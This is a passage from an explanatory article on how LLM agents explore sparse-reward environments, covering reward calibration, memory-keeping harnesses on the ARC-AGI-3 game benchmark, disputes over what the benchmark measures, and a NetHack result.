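where "clip" raises negative numbers to 0 and lowers numbers above 1 to 1. If p and q differ by 0.1 or less, the reward is 1. If they differ by 0.6 or more, it is −1. With calibration, inventory checks made up 14.3% of actions.

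The table shows LLaMA3-8B's success rates on the validation tasks for the cooking game, ScienceWorld and WebShop.

| Training | Cooking game | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 36.1% | 28.9% |
| PPO with the environment's score | 27.9% | 26.0% | 30.7% |
| PPO with the model's grades added | 28.5% | 38.9% | 30.9% |
| MISE, with grades and calibration | 34.7% | 43.4% | 31.3% |

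In the cooking game, the grades added little until the researchers calibrated them. Random grades lowered the success rate to 23.7%, below PPO alone, so the content of the grades mattered. Yao and colleagues also labelled 764 actions by hand, and the model's judgments matched 67% of those labels before training and 72% after MISE.

MISE can be used without knowing where anything is, but its calibration needs a score that varies. In a key hunt where every attempt fails, the score q is always 0. The calibration reward is then highest when the model rates no more than a tenth of its actions as useful, so it would train the model to rate careful searching, along with aimless wandering, as useless. The share of actions that are useful differs from the share of points earned, most of all in a long search that earns nothing until the end.

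### Comparing past attempts without training

An agent with fixed weights can also infer what counts as progress. *Dual-Scale World Memory for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes GLoW, a system built for Jericho, a collection of text adventures in which points are rare. GLoW keeps a record of attempts that led to valuable discoveries. It also compares several attempts to infer which actions brought the agent closer to a better result, and uses those inferences to guide further exploration.

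GLoW performed about as well as the best reinforcement-learning methods with 100 to 800 times fewer interactions. With stronger language models, it beat all earlier methods on four of six difficult games. It probably needed fewer interactions partly because the models were trained on a lot of text about adventure games, which may have included walkthroughs of some of these games.

The method needs repeated attempts and some way to tell good ones from bad ones, but it doesn't need the location of the goal. In a game that gave no points until the end, the agent would have to judge the value of its discoveries without a score to check against.

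### The need to know where the goal is

Only someone who knows where the goal is can reward an agent for getting closer to it. This can be a reasonable requirement in training, where a designer can hide a key, use its location to calculate rewards, and then test the agent in new rooms without those rewards. To train an agent to search a large program for faults, the designer would need past faults whose locations are known. The agent would still have to search for a new fault without being told how close it was.

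Even in training, a distance reward can penalise good searching. If the key is equally likely to be anywhere in a room, an agent that starts its sweep in the east has made as good a choice as one that starts in the west. Whichever agent happens to walk towards the key gets the higher reward, so the comparison between attempts partly reflects luck. The problem is smaller in *ZeroVLN*, because the agent has written directions and moving closer is usually a sign that it followed them.

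Rewards for novelty or coverage avoid this problem because they don't use the goal's location. But this also means the agent gets the same reward for searching an empty corner as for searching the one with the key.

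## How memory and tools changed results on games without instructions

In the key hunt, the agent knows it needs a key but not where the key is. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, the designers also hide the goal. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the agent gets a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take. Nobody tells it the rules or which shapes on the screen are objects, and it earns no reward for partial progress.

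According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the benchmark, the games contain no text and require only basic ideas that all people share. A language model's training on text about keys and doors therefore helps it less in these games than in DoorKey.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The human baseline for each level is the median action count among players who completed it. The formula published at launch divides the human count by the agent's count, squares the result and caps it at 1. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. An agent that never finishes the level scores 0, so a very low score can come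 from failing levels or from solving them with many extra actions.

### What an uneventful action can show

The agent never sees this score. After each action it gets only the new screen and the current level number, so reaching the next level is the only clear sign of success. Rewards are as sparse as in the key hunt, but the agent can learn much more between them because most actions could change something on the screen.

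An action that changes nothing can still be informative. Suppose an agent has eight equally likely theories of what a button does, and four of them predict that pressing it now will move a blue square. If the square stays where it is, the agent can rule out those four theories and gains 1 bit of information. The first miss in the 64-cell key hunt gave only about 0.023 bits.

Because the games are deterministic, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one press is enough to rule out a theory about a button in that situation. The theory may still hold elsewhere. If the square didn't move because it was against a wall, an agent that concludes "this button does nothing" has wrongly rejected the theory that the button moves the square, when it could have learned that walls block the move. To use the result later, the agent has to remember what it tried, what it expected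 and what happened.

### Scores on the semi-private games

ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games and tests models on 55 others, which it calls semi-private. Developers can study the public games while they build an agent, so a score on one set can't substitute for a score on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same harness.

ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately plain. It has no tools, and the model carries information forward by writing notes to read later. On the semi-private games, the best model at launch scored 0.51%. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest verified score at the end of June, 1.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

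ARC Prize changed the test slightly when it evaluated Opus 4.8, rewriting the default prompt to explicitly invite the model to carry information forward (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). It didn't retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost an estimated $40,000. The new prompt may account for some of the rise to 1.5%, but it can't explain the rise from 7.78% to 62.7%, since both of those models came after the change.

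### Keeping the model's reasoning

GPT-5.6 Sol's developers thought a score of 7.8% was suspiciously low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the shortfall to two features of the official harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the plans and guesses that led to them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full screen takes at least 4,096 characters, one for each cell, so the model could see at most about 42 past screens.

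Suppose the agent pulls a lever on its tenth move because it suspects the lever opens a gate, and the gate stays shut. On the eleventh move, it can see that it pulled the lever and that nothing changed, but not why it pulled the lever. By the sixtieth move, it can no longer see the pull either, and it may try the lever again.

OpenAI ran the games with two settings that it uses in its own products. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. If the model guesses that a lever opens a gate and then finds that it doesn't, both the guess and the result stay in the conversation. With the second, compaction, the model summarises the conversation when it grows too long and continues from the summary. The summary can record in one line that the lever doesn't open the gate, even after the game screens that showed this are gone.

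Together, the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to about a sixth. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI reported only the settings' combined effect, so the contribution of each is unknown.

More history doesn't always help. Wan and colleagues found that small models did better when the harness deleted old exchanges. In these games, however, an agent needs the rules it discovered early on to solve later levels. A summary can keep those rules while removing the repetitive record around them.

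### The same model with two harnesses

ARC Prize later made the comparison itself, using GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. Its second harness, called the Provider Adapter, lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives Astra's scores at each reasoning level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
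|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra needed a lot of reasoning to do well, as one would expect if it had to work out the game again at every move. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference to how well it did. In the games Astra solved with both, it was about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter and used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

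In the bottom row, reasoning was turned off, so the adapter should have had little or no private reasoning to keep, yet it still raised the score by more than 60 points. Compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter handles the conversation, probably accounts for most of that gain. Oddly, Astra did better on the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then did more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness kept.

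With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that a leading model tends either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected even AI that could solve the games to need many more exploratory actions than people.

Other developers' models also improve when they can use their own memory features. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores that ARC Prize released in December for three newer models. The adapter scores in the table for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

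| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 scores well above the other three with the standard harness, so it seems to be the best of the four at choosing what to write down. With the adapter, all four score close to the maximum, so the games can no longer be used to rank them.

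*Results* doesn't label the harness used for each score, and its single ARC-AGI-3 column appears to mix scores from the standard harness and the adapter. Fable 5.2's 97.7% must come from the adapter, because its standard score is much lower. The column lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, which makes GPT-6's advantage look larger than it was. GPT-5.6's score is from the standard harness, with which GPT-6 scored 62.7%.

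Many cheaper models still score very low. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 0.17%.

### Writing the game as a program

A model that keeps its earlier reasoning still has to notice on its own when an old result contradicts its current theory. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, makes that check part of the procedure. It has the model write its theory of the game as a program that predicts what each action will do.

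The model first decides which groups of cells are objects and which of their properties matter, such as position or colour. It then writes a program of rules for how an action changes those objects, tests it against the record of past actions and screens, and revises it wherever a prediction is wrong. Once the program fits the record, the model uses it to plan, carries out the plan in the real game, and compares the new screens with the predicted ones.

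For example, the first version of the program might contain the rule that pressing "right" moves the blue square one cell. If the agent then presses "right" and the square doesn't move, the program fails on that entry in the record, and the model has to change the rule, perhaps by adding that walls block the square. Every later version must also reproduce the failed press, so a return to the rejected rule would fail the test. A written note doesn't provide this safeguard.

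Planning inside the program also saves actions, because the agent can try a thousand routes in its own copy of the game without any of them counting towards its score.

On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, and 95.35% with Schema. Schema scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together.

For these results, Zeng and colleagues first ran every game with Opus 4.8, or with GPT-5.6 Sol at its second-highest reasoning setting. If the score was below 80, they ran the game again with Fable 5, or with Sol at its highest setting, and kept the better score. An agent meeting a game for the first time can't retry this way, because it can't see its score and its wasted actions still count. The retries make Schema's lead over the other two set-ups look larger than it would on a single attempt, although retrying across 25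 games couldn't turn a weak method into one that scores 95%.

Astra wrote similar programs when ARC Prize ran it with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program for finding routes. It later added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and a script that checked its predictions against what it saw.

PRO-LONG keeps the full history in a log outside the conversation, and the agent retrieves only the parts it needs. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, uses this design for its ARC-AGI-3 harness. If the agent makes a bad move, the harness writes it to a log file, which the agent can consult before planning its next batch of moves. According to the toolkit's developers, the PRO-LONG research found that this approach scored about as well as two harnesses that were more specialised, one of them Schema, and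 used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens. An agent that can look up what it has already tried may therefore not need a complete program of the game.

### A supervisor for agents that get stuck

An agent can keep perfect records and still pursue a bad idea for too long. AVO, a harness from NVIDIA (2026), addresses this by adding a supervisor that watches the whole search and can step in when progress stalls. The main agent reviews the information it has, plans, acts and evaluates the result, using tools and a memory that persists through the task.

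NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up programs for graphics chips, where it explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions. The agent got regular feedback in this work because it could time each new version. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept the same agent but changed the tools and the method of evaluation. In the games, an action that does nothing adds a result to the agent's memory, and a long run of such actions gives the supervisor a reason to suggest another approach. The agents that settled on a decoy hill or paced back and forth in a corner had nothing to interrupt them in this way. But the supervisor's job is harder in a game than in programming, since useful exploration can also go a long time without visible progress.

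With Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA compares this with 30% for Opus 5 alone. That baseline matches the 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists semi-private scores, so the 70-point difference seems to reflect both AVO and the switch from semi-private to public games. NVIDIA's comparison with another agent system, VISTA, is more useful for judging the design. AVO used 12% fewer actions than VISTA.

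### Files of rejected ideas

The systems above rely on some of the most capable models available. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's 2026 competition that used an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The entry ran on a single graphics card for nine hours without internet access.

The agent tests a theory about the game with a short batch of actions, then records the outcome in files. The files list rules it has confirmed, theories it has ruled out, and scripts it can reuse. When the conversation fills up and a new one begins, the agent still has the files.

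For example, if the agent suspects that a green shape is a switch, it might walk onto the shape and press each button once. If nothing changes, it notes in the file that these actions had no effect on the shape. The next conversation starts with that note instead of the original suspicion. Short batches limit how many actions the agent wastes on a wrong theory, but a single action would often be too little to test one.

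The system scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, which entrants can see during the competition. This leaderboard is separate from the set of 25 public games. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

The agent had no trained exploration policy, and nobody trained the model on the test games. But the files don't fully explain the result. One of the selected entries switched after six hours to weights trained with reinforcement learning, and much of the work went into making a 176-billion-parameter model run fast enough on one card. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design, training and engineering choices.

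### Weak exploration or lost memory

When scores were still below 1%, ARC Prize attributed them to failures of reasoning. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it reviewed 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively on the semi-private games. The attempts showed three systematic kinds of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

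When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, the model also seemed slow and confused, but OpenAI blamed much of the confusion on the harness. Replays alone can't settle this disagreement, because an agent that reasons badly can make the same mistake as one that has lost its earlier reasoning. Changing the harness while keeping the model fixed is a better test, and in both OpenAI's experiment and ARC Prize's own results with Astra, losing memory lowered scores a great deal.

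Memory was only part of the problem for the earlier models. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3% on the public games, where OpenAI estimated from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. (The human average is below 100% because the baseline leaves out players who didn't complete a level.) Schema raised Sol's score to 95.35% by giving it a better method of investigating, so Sol had been exploring poorly even with its memory. Astra did far better than Sol with the standard harness, where both had to rely on their notes.

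### Whether the harness counts

ARC Prize and OpenAI also disagreed about what the benchmark should measure. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and that the model itself should select what to keep in memory. It thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize also replied to OpenAI that giving every model the same plain interface makes the comparison fair.

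OpenAI replies that no benchmark measures a model alone. Its models learned in training to keep their private reasoning as they work, and they keep it in the products people use. A harness that removes this reasoning tests the models under conditions they weren't trained for and don't normally run under. The two sides also disputed whether the standard harness was equally fair to everyone, since it may have used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

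The adapter score is the better guide to how well an agent will explore in ordinary use. The adapter gives the model back its own earlier thoughts, but it contains no facts about the games and doesn't suggest any moves. The people who set the human baseline could also remember what they had been thinking a minute before. Some of the coverage took ARC Prize's side, and the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the software too much credit for Astra's 99.9%.

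Scores from PRO-LONG and Schema reflect both the model and its code tools. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no scratch pad and couldn't run programs, so these scores are a poor comparison with people. They still show what an agent can do with such tools, which many working agents have.

ARC Prize objects more strongly to harnesses whose designers built their own understanding of a game into them. At launch, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude's score on a variant of one game from 0.25% to 97.1%, Particle News reported. On another game, the model scored zero with or without the harness. The designers had done part of the exploring themselves, and their discoveries didn't carry over. Any high score on the public games may reflect this kind of help, which isn't a concern for the adapter results on the semi-private games.

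Since September, ARC Prize has published both kinds of score for models it tests. The gap between them shows how much a model depends on having its memory kept for it.

### NetHack with the source code open

In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to find out the rules by acting. In NetHack, which GPT-6 Astra won in September 2026, the agent could read them. NetHack is a long dungeon game in which the player has to retrieve an amulet from deep underground and escape with it, and death ends the game for good. Astra played with the game's documentation and source code open.

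Such knowledge can replace feedback that the game doesn't give. A NetHack player at a dead end can search the neighbouring squares for a hidden door, but a failed search looks the same whether or not a door is there. According to the source code, each search finds an adjacent hidden door with probability 1/7, given ordinary luck and no special equipment. If there is a door, the chance of missing it 15 times in a row is (6/7)¹⁵, or about 10%. It is therefore reasonable to move on after 15 failed searches, but a player who doesn't know the odds can't tell that.

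The game generates a new dungeon each time, so Astra couldn't look up where the doors were in the source code and still had to explore. But it could look up what its actions did and how much to infer from a failure, which an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to work out for itself. The win is therefore good evidence that a model can sustain a long search when it knows the rules, but much weaker evidence that it could discover them.
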